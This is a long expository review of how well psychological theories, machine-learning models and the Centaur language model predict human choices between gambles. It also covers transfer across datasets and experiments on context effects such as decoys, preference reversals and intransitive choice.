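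Seror tried a more economical way of switching. His model has 12 fixed rules with no constants to fit. Four rules compare the gambles' worst payoffs, best payoffs, most likely payoffs, or the midpoints between worst and best. Two look at the most striking contrasts between payoffs, two try to limit regret, and two avoid disappointing outcomes. The last two always pick the left or always pick the right option. For each problem, a formula with 12 inputs, such as the gap in expected value, decides how much weight each rule gets:

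weight of rule f ∝ exp(α_f + β_f·z)

Here z is the list of inputs, and α and β are the fitted constants. The predicted choice rate for an option is the total weight of the rules that recommend it, leaving out any rules that can't distinguish between the two options. One rule serves as the baseline, so the model has 11 × 13 = 143 constants. Its error was 0.0117, almost as low as the mixture's 0.0114, and it predicted better than the mixture until more than about 70% of the data was used for training.

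The simple rules explain less than this suggests. The "always left" and "always right" rules together received 54% of the weight. Seror interprets this mainly as inattention, but notes that the two rules may also absorb errors left by the others. The formula can move weight from "always left" to "always right" when the right option has the higher expected value, so these two rules alone amount to a logistic regression on the 12 inputs. The formula therefore contains a statistical model as well as rules of thumb. When Seror refit the model without the two rules, the pattern among the remaining ten persisted.

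Among those ten, the rule that follows the most striking contrast had the largest weight (9.4%), followed by a regret rule (7.4%) and the rule that follows the most likely payoff (6.0%). The contrast and most likely payoff rules were also important in the 2018 competition data, where Seror found that together they recovered 71% of the excess concentration he measured with all eight rules.

Description length gives a way to decide whether the mixture's networks are worth their weights. If a model's prediction misses the true choice rate p by d, it needs roughly this many extra bits for each choice:

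extra bits ≈ d² / (2p(1 − p) ln 2)

The 9,831 problems contain about 790,000 choices. By this formula, the 143-constant model shortens the record of those choices by more than 20,000 bits compared with learned prospect theory. That is far more than the 1,400 or so bits needed to store its constants at ten bits each. The mixture of theories would save less than 1,000 bits more, which is probably less than its networks would take to store.

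The mixture's flexibility also counts against it. When Seror fitted the models to scrambled data, the mixture matched a substantial amount of meaningless variation, while the model with fixed rules matched almost none.

Peterson and colleagues instead suggested that small datasets had kept psychological theories simple, and that theories will have to become more complex to capture the patterns in larger datasets. The comparison with prospect theory supports them, since no version with a single pair of curves comes close to the best models. But theories seem to need only modestly more complexity, because going from a handful of constants to 143 removes about two-thirds of learned prospect theory's avoidable error.

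### Does theory still help when data are plentiful?

Before the ladder, Bourgin and colleagues used choices13k to find out how much data a network needs before theory stops helping. As with the competition data, they trained a network first on BEAST's predictions, this time for the 100,000 random problems, and then on real choices. They adjusted it in small steps during the second stage so that it would keep what it had learned from BEAST. A second network of the same design started from random weights and learned only from the real choices.

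| Share of training data | Advantage of starting from BEAST (reduction in squared error) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.023 |
| 4% | 0.006 |
| 25% | 0.0009 |
| 50% | 0.0003 |
| 75% | 0.0002 |
| 100% | 0.00002 |

With 4% of the training data, or about 400 problems, the network that started from BEAST had an error of 0.0138, slightly lower than a random forest's error with all the data. With the full training set of about 10,400 problems, the two networks had nearly the same error, at 0.00945 and 0.00947. Starting from BEAST meant the network didn't have to learn certain patterns from the data, but a network could learn them given enough problems. This pretraining remains useful where data are scarce. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) applies it to gambles described in words, using 20,000 numerical problems labeled by BEAST.

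The later results for BEAST-GB, the hybrid of BEAST and boosted trees that won the 2018 competition, seem to point the other way. In the November 2025 journal article, Plonsky and colleagues reported that BEAST-GB predicts better than neural networks trained on extensive data. In their 2024 manuscript, BEAST-GB had an error of 0.00842 on the 9,831 problems, compared with 0.0113 for the unconstrained network as Peterson's team had trained it. With only 176 training problems, 2% of the total, BEAST-GB had an error of 0.0111, lower than that of the network trained on about 9,000.

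BEAST-GB is 96.2% complete on this dataset when random guessing is the baseline, and would be about 91% complete if the baseline were learned expected utility.

Peterson and colleagues had used the unconstrained network to estimate how well the best possible theory would do, but BEAST-GB's lower error shows that the network missed a fair amount of structure. The network's avoidable error was about three times as large as BEAST-GB's. Both the network and the mixture of theories were about 88% complete, whereas the mixture would be 100% complete if the network were the standard.

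To find out how much of BEAST-GB's lead comes from psychological theory, Plonsky and colleagues removed the theory piece by piece and retrained the model on all the training data.

| Version of BEAST-GB | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.00842 |
| Without BEAST's prediction | 0.00856 |
| Without the features based on BEAST's mechanisms | 0.00877 |
| Without either | 0.00915 |
| Unconstrained network, for comparison | 0.0113 |

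Removing BEAST's prediction did not significantly change the model's error, though in the competition, with far fewer problems to learn from, it had more than doubled the error. The features based on BEAST's mechanisms still helped. With neither the prediction nor these features, the model's avoidable error would rise by about half, which supports Plonsky and colleagues' conclusion that even thousands of problems can't fully replace theory.

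The version without BEAST still kept three-quarters of BEAST-GB's lead over the network. It used only the numbers that define each problem and some obvious quantities, such as the difference in expected value, so most of the lead comes from boosted trees and simple summaries of the gambles. Seror's boosted trees, trained on summary statistics, also did well. Their error was 0.0096, lower than that of the mixture or his own rules. Because machine learning methods perform so differently, it is hard to compare theory with machine learning as a whole.

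With its original constants, BEAST was only 65.8% complete on choices13k, but Plonsky and colleagues refitted a version that is easier to compute, and it reached 88.3%, level with the unconstrained network. This less conspicuous result matters more for compression, because a psychological model that takes a few pages to describe captured as much structure as a network that could have learned nearly any function of the two gambles. By the formula above, BEAST-GB's further gain over the refitted BEAST would save about 8,000 bits. But trees on the scale of those that won the 2018 competition would take tens of thousands of bits to state, so the refitted BEAST probably gives the shorter total description, even with this much data.

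### Experiments that BEAST predicted badly

The problems in choices13k came from a space of problems that BEAST's designers had built. Plonsky and colleagues therefore also tested BEAST-GB on 1,565 choice problems that Lisheng He, Pantelis Analytis and Sudeep Bhatia assembled from 15 earlier experiments by various researchers. Each gamble in this set has at most two payoffs, people chose once without feedback, and in many problems one gamble has a far higher expected value than the other.

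On these problems BEAST was only 36% complete. It gives expected value a large fixed weight, but people in several of the experiments paid little attention to it. BEAST still ranked the problems fairly well by how many people would take a given option, and its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the actual choice rates. Its errors were systematic, so the boosted trees could correct them. BEAST-GB was 94.8% complete, better than any of the 53 behavioral models that He and his coauthors had fitted.

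The best of the 53, a version of cumulative prospect theory, which dates from 1992, was 93.8% complete, within a percentage point of BEAST-GB. Researchers fitted it to individuals and then averaged its predictions, so it had many more constants than one formula for everybody would need. These problems were simple gambles without feedback. The large gains from context and machine learning appear on the wider range of problems in choices13k, where people also had feedback.

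BEAST-GB could also predict experiments it had not been trained on. Plonsky and colleagues trained it on 14 of the 15 experiments, used it to predict the remaining one, and repeated this for each experiment. Its completeness averaged 85.3%, about ten percentage points lower than when the training data included other people and problems from the same experiment.

Some problems had appeared in more than one experiment, which allowed a harder comparison. If 60% of people took a gamble in one laboratory, the obvious prediction for the same gamble in another is 60%. BEAST-GB's error was 10% lower than this method's, and none of the 53 behavioral models beat it. An observed choice rate includes one group's sampling noise and anything peculiar to that experiment, while BEAST-GB's prediction draws on hundreds of other problems. BEAST-GB's completeness varied across the unseen experiments, with a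 standard deviation of 11 points.

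## Do models trained in one setting predict choices in another?

BEAST-GB's completeness fell by about ten points when it predicted experiments outside its training data. When researchers test a model on held-back choices from the same dataset, those choices come from the same pool of people, who worked for the same pay, read the same instructions and saw the same mix of payoffs. Learning the quirks of that experiment therefore raises the model's score, as does learning how people choose. In a new setting, only the patterns found in both settings help it predict.

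Transfer also shortens the description, because researchers have to state a rule's constants only once if it holds everywhere.

### From the laboratory to the internet

The problems in the 2015 competition and choices13k come from the same space, but students in Israeli laboratories answered the first set and American online workers answered the second. Thomas and colleagues trained models on each dataset and tested them on both. The table gives mean squared errors, times 100, on each dataset's test problems.

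| Model | Trained on | Error in the laboratory | Error on choices13k |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEAST | Laboratory | 0.98 | 2.53 |
| Random forest | Laboratory | 1.10 | 1.76 |
| Network that started from BEAST | Laboratory | 0.53 | 2.77 |
| Random forest | choices13k | 1.44 | 1.03 |
| Network that started from BEAST | choices13k | 1.38 | 1.00 |
| Network that started from random weights | choices13k | 1.94 | 1.30 |
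| Peterson's unconstrained network | choices13k | 2.01 | 1.33 |

The network that best predicted choices in the laboratory was the worst at predicting choices online. Transfer in the other direction was also poor. Every model trained on choices13k did worse on the laboratory problems than BEAST, whose six parameters were fitted to 90 problems.

The network that started from random weights predicted new problems from choices13k almost as well as its training problems, with errors of 1.30 and 1.25, so ordinary overfitting doesn't explain its poor predictions for the other dataset. The people in the two datasets seem to have chosen differently.

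Thomas and colleagues gave the choices13k problems to two networks, one trained on laboratory data and one on online data, and looked at where their predictions disagreed. The raw payoffs and probabilities explained only 12% of the variation in the disagreement. Adding simple summaries, such as the difference in expected value, raised this to 49%, and adding features from psychological theories raised it to 58%. The most informative features all measured how much better one gamble was than the other. As that difference grew, the laboratory network predicted that a larger share of people would choose the better gamble, while the online network predicted something closer to an even split.

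The difference is easiest to see when one gamble dominates the other, meaning that it is at least as likely to reach any given payoff and more likely to reach some. In 95% of such laboratory problems, between 84% and 100% of choices went to the dominant gamble. In the online choices13k data, the range was 62% to 97%. Some of the extra width is sampling noise, since about 16 people answered each online problem, compared with more than 120 students for each laboratory problem. But sampling noise would widen the range in both directions, and the online range is lower at both ends.

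### Two numbers that explain most of the gap

Thomas and colleagues then tried to turn the laboratory network's predictions into online ones by adding noise. If the network predicts a choice rate of p, the adjusted prediction is

p₁ = pᶠ / (pᶠ + (1 − p)ᶠ)

adjusted rate = g/2 + (1 − g)p₁

The first line moves everyone's choice probabilities closer to 50% by multiplying the log-odds by f. The second adds a share g of people who guess. The best estimates were 0.62 for f and 27.6% for g. Together, these adjustments change a laboratory prediction of 95% to 76%, and one of 60% to 55%. The adjusted rate can't go above 86%, whatever the laboratory network predicts.

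These two numbers cut the error on choices13k's training problems from 2.69 to 1.49, and on its test problems from 2.77 to 1.53. Networks trained directly on choices13k had test errors between 1.00 and 1.34, so the adjustment closes 70% to 87% of the gap, depending on which network is used for comparison. Most of the difference between the datasets can therefore be described with two numbers. The adjustment also brought the two networks' predictions closer together than a regression on all the features did.

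The datasets in this comparison contain only choice rates, so the 27.6% may not be the share of workers who guessed. The rates would be the same whether a quarter of the workers always guessed or every worker guessed a quarter of the time. Researchers would need each person's answers to tell these apart. The check that removed workers who nearly always picked the same side would not have caught anyone who pressed keys at random.

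### How much of choices13k is about its participants?

Some of what Peterson's team found is probably specific to their sample. The clearest example is the mixture of theories model, which uses a fixed choice rate when one gamble is worse in every outcome. The model learned that rate from workers, who took inferior gambles more often than students did.

Guessing could also account for part of the apparent context dependence. Suppose that everyone who pays attention values each gamble separately, and that 90% of them choose A over B and 90% choose B over C. The odds multiply, so about 99% choose A over C. If 27.6% of people guess, the three observed rates are 79%, 79% and 85%. A model that values each gamble separately and ignores guessing would use the first two rates to predict 93% for the last pair, while an unconstrained network can learn the correct 85%. The network would then predict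 better even though nobody's valuation depended on the alternative. Adding a guessing rate to the simpler models in Peterson's comparison would show how much of the network's advantage comes from guessing. Guessing can't explain all the evidence for context, though, because BEAST, which compares the options directly, also beat the older theories in the laboratory.

The settings differed in more than their participants. The students earned much more, about 45 shekels each on average, and made more choices on each problem. The laboratory isn't a perfect standard either. Thomas and colleagues cite one study in which online workers did better than laboratory participants on an attention check, but also a meta-analysis that was very critical of data from Mechanical Turk. Peterson's team had tested their models on people from Prolific, a different recruitment site, which makes it less likely that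 the results depend on one website, though that sample was also online. The team does not appear to have published a reply to the critique.

### When the gambles change

Thomas and colleagues changed the people but kept the same space of problems. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2023) studied transfers in which the gambles usually changed too. They collected 44 sets of valuations from 14 papers, one of which had samples from 30 countries. In each set, people had stated the guaranteed amount of money they considered as good as a gamble with two possible payoffs.

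Within a single set, flexible algorithms had a small advantage. A random forest and a kernel regression, which predicts from the most similar gambles in the data, each predicted better than expected utility and prospect theory in 38 of the 44 sets. Prospect theory's typical prediction error was on average 6% larger than the random forest's, and expected utility's was 21% larger than the random forest's.

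The researchers then trained each model on one set and tested it on another, for every pair of sets. They divided each error by the lowest error that any model achieved when fitted to the target set. A score of 1 means that the transferred model predicted as well as the best fitted model, and a score of 2 means that its typical error was twice as large. The middle 90% of scores ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. The random forest often transferred well, but its worst scores were much higher than prospect theory's.

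The researchers also worked out how far such a range can be trusted for a set that nobody has collected yet. With n sets, r of them used for training, and a range that runs up to the τ quantile of the scores and down to the matching lower one, the chance that a new score falls inside is at least

2τ(n − r)/(n + 1) − 1

With 44 sets, one training set and τ = 0.95, this comes to about 81%. The guarantee assumes that the new set resembles the old ones as closely as the old ones resemble each other. That might not be true of choices between pensions, for example.

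Flexible algorithms had trouble when the gambles changed, but they transferred as well as the theories to new groups of people. In the 30-country study, people in 29 of the countries valued the same 27 gambles, and those in the last country valued 23 of them. When Andrews and colleagues moved models between these countries, the ranges of raw errors were almost identical for all the methods. This suggests that any peculiarities the random forest learned about one group did not make it transfer worse than the theories.

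An example adapted from the paper shows why. Suppose a gamble pays $10 or nothing with equal probability, and people value it at $3. Expected utility with the utility curve x^0.58 fits this, and so does a decision tree that predicts $3 for everything. If people in another country value the same gamble at $4, both models miss by $1. Now suppose the gamble changes instead, so that it pays $20 with a 10% chance and $10 otherwise, and people value it at $11. Expected utility predicts about $10.90, while the tree still predicts $3. Expected utility does better because it applies the same curve to both gambles, while nothing in the tree relates one gamble to the other.

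Andrews and colleagues could predict from the gambles, without using any valuations, how much worse the random forest would do than prospect theory. The best single predictor was whether the larger payoff varied in the training set. In three of the 44 sets, every gamble had the same two payoffs and only the probabilities changed. When the models were trained on one of these three, the forest's error was on average about 5.5 times that of prospect theory, compared with about 1.4 times for the other training sets.

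Those three sets account for 129 of the 1,892 transfers, or 7%. The upper figure of 6.42 marks the worst 5% of transfers, so it may mostly reflect these extreme cases. The more typical disadvantage is smaller but still substantial, and it shrank when the researchers trained on three sets instead of one. This may help explain why BEAST-GB, which learned from 14 experiments, transferred fairly well.

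The same reasoning fits the results from choices13k. When the people change and the problems stay similar, a theory does little to limit the rise in prediction error. BEAST's error rose from 0.98 in the laboratory to 2.53 on the internet, nearly as high as the network's.

### A language model trained on 160 experiments

Centaur is the most ambitious attempt at transfer. To build Centaur, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, wrote out the data from 160 psychology experiments as text, including the instructions, what each person saw, what they chose and what happened next. The collection, Psych-101, covers about 60,000 people and 10.7 million choices in tasks such as gambles, slot machines, memory tests and categorization. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1, an open language model with 70 billion parameters, to predict each choice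 from the text before it. They left the original model unchanged and trained an add-on, called an adapter, that is 0.15% of its size.

The researchers tested Centaur first on people missing from the training data, then on three experiments that were progressively less like those in it. The first gave a familiar task a new cover story, with flying carpets instead of spaceships. The next added a third slot machine to a game that had two. The last used logical reasoning questions from a law school admission test, which the researchers had deliberately kept out of the training data. The table gives the average number of bits needed per answer, converted from the paper's units, and lower is better.

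| Test | Centaur | Llama before tuning | Psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| New cover story | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Third slot machine | 0.61 | 0.89 | 1.41 |
| Logical reasoning | 2.38 | 2.77 | – |

Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than the specialized psychological models in all but one of the experiments where such a model was available. It also did better than untuned Llama on six other kinds of task, including moral dilemmas and economic games, though the difference on one of the six could have been due to chance.

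Centaur has an advantage in the comparison with psychological models because it reads a person's earlier choices before predicting the next one, and so can adapt to that person. Binz and colleagues fitted each psychological model with one set of constants for everybody. For the new experiments, they took those constants from the most similar experiment in the training data. In the experiment with three slot machines, the psychological model scored close to the 1.58 bits per choice expected from random guessing, so little of what it had learned carried over.

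### Why Centaur beats the noise ceiling

On choices13k, Centaur's predictions were substantially better than the estimated noise ceiling. A model can beat this ceiling if it sees more than the problem itself, because the standard estimate holds only for models that don't. Centaur also sees the person's earlier choices, including those on the same problem, since the workers in choices13k answered each problem in blocks of five choices.

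Suppose half of all people take a certain gamble, and each person repeats her previous answer 90% of the time. A model given only the problem needs one bit for every choice. A model also given the previous answer needs one bit for the first choice in a block of five but only 0.47 for each of the other four, or 0.58 on average. It predicts better than any model given only the problem could, yet it has no more information about why people like the gamble.

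When Binz and colleagues had Centaur predict each answer without the person's earlier ones, its performance fell to roughly half of the estimated ceiling. That is about level with the psychological model, which is a short theory, while Centaur has 70 billion parameters. So most of Centaur's advantage on these gambles came from the history of the person's choices. Centaur might have done better if its training had included isolated answers, because nearly every choice in Psych-101 comes with a history.

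### What does Centaur learn from?

Xie and Zhu (2025) argue in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that much of Centaur's success on other tasks also comes from patterns in people's earlier answers. People often repeat or alternate their answers, and a model can exploit that without using any information about the task. Xie and Zhu found that Centaur could outperform psychological models even without a description of the task, and that it did worse than those models on other tasks when the choice history was removed.

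In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) ran a similar test on the four tasks where Centaur had done best. Centaur still beat the psychological models on all four when they removed the instructions, but on only two when they removed everything except the record of key presses. When they replaced the instructions with one to press J every time, Centaur kept predicting the choices people had actually made instead of predicting J, and again did better than the psychological models.

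Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't really understand instructions. The J test is weak evidence for this, because the rest of the text showed that the person wasn't pressing J every time, so the best prediction was that she would carry on as before. The record of key presses is stronger evidence, because it contains no information about the task. But Centaur did significantly better with the full text than with any of the altered versions, so it was using more than the sequence of keys.

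A harder test is to let the model make the choices itself. Suppose one slot machine pays more often at first and another pays more often later. A model that always predicts "the same as last time" will be right on most turns, because people rarely switch, but if it plays the game itself, it will stay with the first machine forever. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) found that Centaur predicted choices in such a game better than untuned Llama. When Centaur played, however, it was slower to change machines after the odds changed, and in some runs it never adapted. The choices it predicted came from a simple learning model rather than from people, so this test is weaker evidence about human behavior than the two that follow.

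Luo and colleagues tested Centaur on a game that gives players either one or six free choices. Centaur predicted people's choices as well as a psychological model did, but when it played by itself, it didn't explore more in the longer games, which is the effect the game was designed to reveal. Binz and colleagues had simulated the same game and reported that Centaur earned about as much as people and explored unfamiliar machines to a similar degree. These results can both be true because two players can earn the same average reward with different patterns of choices. In a card-sorting test that was not in Centaur's training data, a specialized model was better than Centaur at both predicting people and behaving like them.

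Other critics object to calling Centaur a model of the mind. *Centaur: A model without a theory* (Bowers et al., 2025) points out that Centaur has none of the basic limits of human cognition and behaves implausibly under simple manipulations. A news report in *Science* (O'Grady, 2025) describes complaints that Centaur can recall far too many digits and respond at superhuman speed. *Not Even Wrong* (Pirolli, 2025) calls it a model of behavior without cognition, and notes that the published paper makes a weaker claim than the 2024 preprint, which presented Centaur as the first truly unified model of human cognition.

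The researchers who built Centaur do not appear to have published a reply to Liu and Ding. Live Science asked them about the findings but had received no answer when it published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* They had already conceded part of the objection in their analysis of the noise ceiling, where they attributed the excess to patterns across a person's answers. Some evidence also suggests that Centaur can be a useful stand-in for people. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents developed theories from fifty experiments in which Centaur simulated the participants. Tests on ten experiments with real people showed that such theories can generalize to humans.

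### How large does the model have to be?

Centaur is a poor compressor if its own length counts. Its adapter contains about 105 million numbers, which take up roughly 1.7 billion bits at the usual precision. Compared with the psychological models, Centaur saves about 0.19 bits per choice, or 2 million bits over all of Psych-101. A more efficient encoding could shorten the adapter, but the adapter would have to shrink more than 800-fold to take up fewer bits than Centaur saves, even if Llama's own length isn't counted.

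Models much smaller than Centaur can match its predictions for new participants. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, August 2026) tuned fourteen language models, with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters, on Psych-101. Matching Centaur took a model with 8 billion parameters when the adapters were smallest, but 600 million were enough with larger adapters, which could change more of the model.

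Tuning improved predictions about ten times as much as increasing model size did. It reduced the number of bits needed to encode an answer from 1.05 to 0.76 for the smallest model in the Qwen family, which has 600 million parameters. Using a model 23 times larger reduced it by only another 0.03. (These figures average over tasks instead of answers, so they aren't comparable with those in the table.) Adding training data also brought diminishing gains. The models may have been close to a limit on how predictable people are in these experiments. The training may also have limited them, since they all learned from the same data by the same method, and Oh and Gobet acknowledge that this method may have missed structure that another could find.

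Model size mattered much more on 18 new experiments. The eight models that Oh and Gobet could compare most fairly were within 0.04 bits of each other on new participants. On the new experiments, they differed by up to 0.35 bits, and the largest model in each family did best. Only three of the fourteen tuned models beat the best untuned one, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Tuning therefore taught the smaller models a good deal about the experiments in Psych-101, but much of what helps with an unfamiliar task seems to come from a large language model's general knowledge.

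Oh and Gobet also tested whether their models relied only on people's past choices. Across 27 experiments, they kept the choices but replaced what people saw and what happened after each choice with generic placeholders. This removed 75.7% of the information the models had gained from tuning and made their predictions worse than chance, so past choices alone can't explain how well the models do. However, the result may exaggerate how much the models use the information that was replaced. A model with no useful information could score at chance by guessing, so a score below chance suggests that the unfamiliar placeholder text also misled the models.

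For at least one task, a short rule did as well as Centaur. Binz and colleagues studied an experiment in which people chose between two products, each rated good or bad by four experts of differing reliability. They prompted DeepSeek-R1, another language model, to explain the choices. Its proposed explanation was that people count the good ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. This rule beat the three in the original study but did much worse than Centaur. It scored 181.7 on the Akaike criterion, where lower is better, and Centaur scored 72.5.

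The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted well and the rule had not. In each case, people had picked the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. So they replaced the strict order of the two steps with a weighted average:

value of a product = σ(r₁ + r₂/2 + r₃/4 + r₄/8) + (1 − σ)(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄)

The r values are the experts' ratings, with the most reliable expert's first. Each is 1 for a good rating and 0 for a bad one, and σ is how much the person favors reliability over the count. With one more constant for noise, this formula scored 71.7, slightly better than Centaur. The researchers fitted both constants to each person and designed the formula after looking at some of the choices it was scored on, so it still needs a test on new people.

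## How much does the value of an option depend on its context?

The formula that matched Centaur values each product by its own ratings, regardless of the other product. Expected utility and prospect theory also value each gamble on its own. Peterson's team found that models predict better when they let the payoffs of one gamble affect the value of the other, but guessing may explain part of that improvement. Experiments that keep the options the same and change only their context test this dependence more directly.

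If each person gives every option a fixed value, adding an option to a menu can't raise another option's choice rate. The new option may replace someone's favorite, but it can't turn an option that wasn't her favorite into one. For options A, B and C,

P(A chosen from A, B and C) ≤ P(A chosen from A and B)

Researchers call this property regularity. It holds for any group of people with different tastes, and even for people whose tastes fluctuate, as long as the menu doesn't change those tastes.

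The formula that Peterson and colleagues used to turn values into choice rates implies a stronger property, independence of irrelevant alternatives. If people choose A twice as often as B when those are the only options, they should still do so when C is added. This can fail even when nobody's values depend on the menu. Suppose half of commuters prefer to drive and half prefer the bus, and all the buses are blue. The bus company then adds red buses that are otherwise identical, and its riders split evenly between the colors. The ratio of drivers to blue-bus riders goes from 1:1 to 2:1, although everyone likes driving and buses as much as before. A violation of regularity is therefore much better evidence of context dependence than a change in a ratio.

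Fixed values also make preferences transitive, so someone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C.

### A useless option that changes the choice

In *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014), 507 people chose between a 73% chance of $197 and a 28% chance of $516. Some of them were also offered a 23% chance of $507, which has both a lower chance of winning and a smaller prize than the $516 gamble. Hardly anyone chose it, but adding it raised the share who chose the $516 gamble from 14% to 28%, which violates regularity.

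Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto first reported this pattern in 1982, and marketing researchers call it the attraction effect. The inferior option is the decoy, the option it resembles is the target, and the remaining option is the competitor.

In the related compromise effect, an option becomes more popular when a new one makes it the middle choice. Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky published the best-known example in 1992, in which about 220 people chose between cameras. With two cameras, priced at about $170 and $240, people split evenly. With a third at about $470, 57% chose the $240 camera and 22% chose the $170 one. The $240 camera's share rose by only seven points, which could be chance in a sample of that size. But among people who chose one of the two original cameras, its share rose from 50% to 72%.

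This difference between the two measures is typical. *Where are the context effects?* (Cai and Pleskac, 2023) combined 29,538 observations from 23 papers. Added options reliably changed the relative shares of the original two, but the attraction and compromise effects only weakly raised the absolute share of the favored option. Clear violations of regularity, like the one with the $516 gamble, are therefore less common than the number of published context effects suggests.

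### Do decoys work on real products?

Frederick and colleagues doubted that the attraction effect matters outside experiments in which numbers describe every attribute. They ran 38 studies, and the table shows some of their results.

| Target | Decoy | Target's share without decoy | With decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28% chance of $516, odds in numbers | 23% chance of $507 | 14% | 28% |
| The same gamble, odds on a wheel | The same, on a wheel | 24% | 26% |
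| $350 television, picture quality as a rating | $339 television with a much lower rating | 33% | 57% |
| $350 television, picture quality as a photo | $339 television with a much worse photo | 53% | 35% |
| Fresh fruit | Spoiled fruit of the same kind | 62% | 63% |
| Grape Kool-Aid, tasted | The same drink, diluted | 53% | 39% |

The attraction effect was significant in four of the five studies that used only numbers, and in two of five that added a picture or a verbal description to the numbers. It was not significant in any of the 27 studies where people could see, taste or touch at least one attribute, or knew it without being given a number. Some decoys seemed to make the target less popular, but most of these reversals could have been due to chance. When Frederick and colleagues repeated the television study with 4,033 web users, the decoy made the target more popular when people saw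 ratings, but had no effect when they saw photos.

Yang and Lynn (2014) had a similarly low success rate in a separate set of experiments, reported in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*. They tried to produce the effect 91 times and got a reliable effect 11 times. Pictures and meaningful verbal descriptions made the effect much smaller.

Huber, Payne and Puto replied that they had meant the effect as a test of theories of choice rather than as a sales technique. They argued that a decoy should work only if people notice that the target beats it and don't already have a strong preference between the other two options. This is a reasonable defense for some of the products. In the hotel and drinks studies, 13% of people chose the decoy, so it can't have been obvious to everyone that it was worse. The defense is less convincing for the gambles on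 wheels, where almost nobody chose the decoy. People seem to have noticed that it was worse, and it still didn't help the target.

Even without a decoy, showing the odds on a wheel instead of in numbers also raised the share of people choosing the $516 gamble, from 14% to 24%. In a similar study with smaller prizes, it raised the share choosing the long shot from 21% to 34%. These effects were almost as large as the effect of adding a decoy.

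The largest test since then, *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect* (Hasan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), found a significant effect in 23 of 24 presentation formats. In the study, 2,293 online workers chose among products such as laptops, apartments and paper towels. The formats differed in whether people saw numbers or bar graphs, whether the options were in rows or columns, and the order of the options. The researchers fixed most of their analysis in advance. People chose the target about 1.5 times as often as the competitor. Of the choices that went to one of those two, the target got 62% with numbers and 58% with graphs.

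These results are easier to reconcile if the important difference is between quantities and qualities rather than between numbers and pictures. *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli* makes this distinction. People perceive a bottle's volume as a quantity and its color as a quality. Bar graphs also show quantities, while the difference between grape and cherry is qualitative. The wheels fit less well, because a shaded area is also a quantity.

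### Prices that contradict choices

The way people state a preference can also change it. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered 173 students pairs of bets with nearly equal expected values. One bet in each pair was likely to win a small amount, such as a 99% chance of $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The other was a long shot, such as a 33% chance of $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students chose between the bets and later put a price on each. Of the 173 students, 127 put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safer bet. Students rarely chose the long shot and then put a higher price on the safer bet.

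The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried in 1979 to show that the finding came from careless experiments. They used real payments and ruled out several other explanations, but people who chose the safer bet still priced the long shot higher 70% of the time. Those who chose the long shot priced the safer bet higher only 13% of the time.

In 1990, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman traced most of the preference reversals to people overpricing long shots, because they give more weight to dollar amounts when they have to answer in dollars. Only about a tenth of the reversals involved intransitive preferences. A model can therefore account for most reversals by giving payoffs more weight in pricing than in choosing, which adds little to its length. But constants fitted to prices such as the Zurich valuations may not hold for choices between the same gambles.

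### Preferences that go in a circle

Tversky had tried to produce intransitive choices in 1969 with five gambles. The first offered 7 chances in 24 of winning $5. Each of the others added one chance in 24 and took 25 cents off the prize, so the last offered 11 chances in 24 of winning $4. He showed the odds on wheels, where a difference of one in 24 is hard to see. He expected people to choose the larger prize when they compared neighboring gambles, but to notice the better odds when they compared the last gamble with the first. He tested 18 students in a first session, picked eight who showed signs of this pattern, and had them choose between each pair 20 times. Most of the eight preferred each gamble to the next, but the last to the first.

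Tversky counted someone as preferring A if she chose it more than half the time. Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober objected in 2011 that this can make consistent people look inconsistent. Suppose that a person's ranking is A, B, C a third of the time, B, C, A a third of the time and C, A, B otherwise. She then chooses A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time each, although every one of her rankings is transitive. But there is a limit to how far fluctuating rankings can go:

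P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

A ranking can satisfy at most two of the three comparisons. So if every choice follows some ranking, even one that changes from choice to choice, the probabilities of the three choices add up to at most 2. If someone made each choice 75% of the time, the total would be 2.25, which would be evidence of truly circular preferences.

The choices in many earlier experiments meet this standard, as do nearly all the choices 18 people made in an experiment by Regenwetter and his coauthors. With five gambles, only about one in twenty possible combinations of choice rates would meet it, so the standard isn't lenient. Some people may still have circular preferences, but a model loses little accuracy by leaving them out. Of the three properties that fixed values imply, transitivity has held up best.

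### Is probability weighting a response to difficulty?

Prospect theory's curves might depend on how hard an option is to evaluate. *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) tested this by removing the risk from gambles. Each gamble was described as 100 boxes of money. For a 10% chance of $25, ten boxes contain $25 and the rest are empty, and the participant gets the contents of one box opened at random. In the gamble's "mirror", the boxes are the same, but the participant gets their average value, which is $2.50 for certain. Valuing the mirror at more or less than $2.50 is therefore a mistake, whatever the participant's attitude to risk.

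Participants valued 12 gambles and their mirrors by comparing each with a list of guaranteed amounts. On average, they overvalued the mirrors of gambles with a small chance of a gain, undervalued the mirrors of those with a large chance, and did the reverse for losses. These patterns were about as strong for mirrors as for gambles. The people who strayed furthest from expected value with mirrors also tended to do so with gambles. Oprea concluded that much of what looks like a taste for or against risk comes from the difficulty of combining many amounts into one value.

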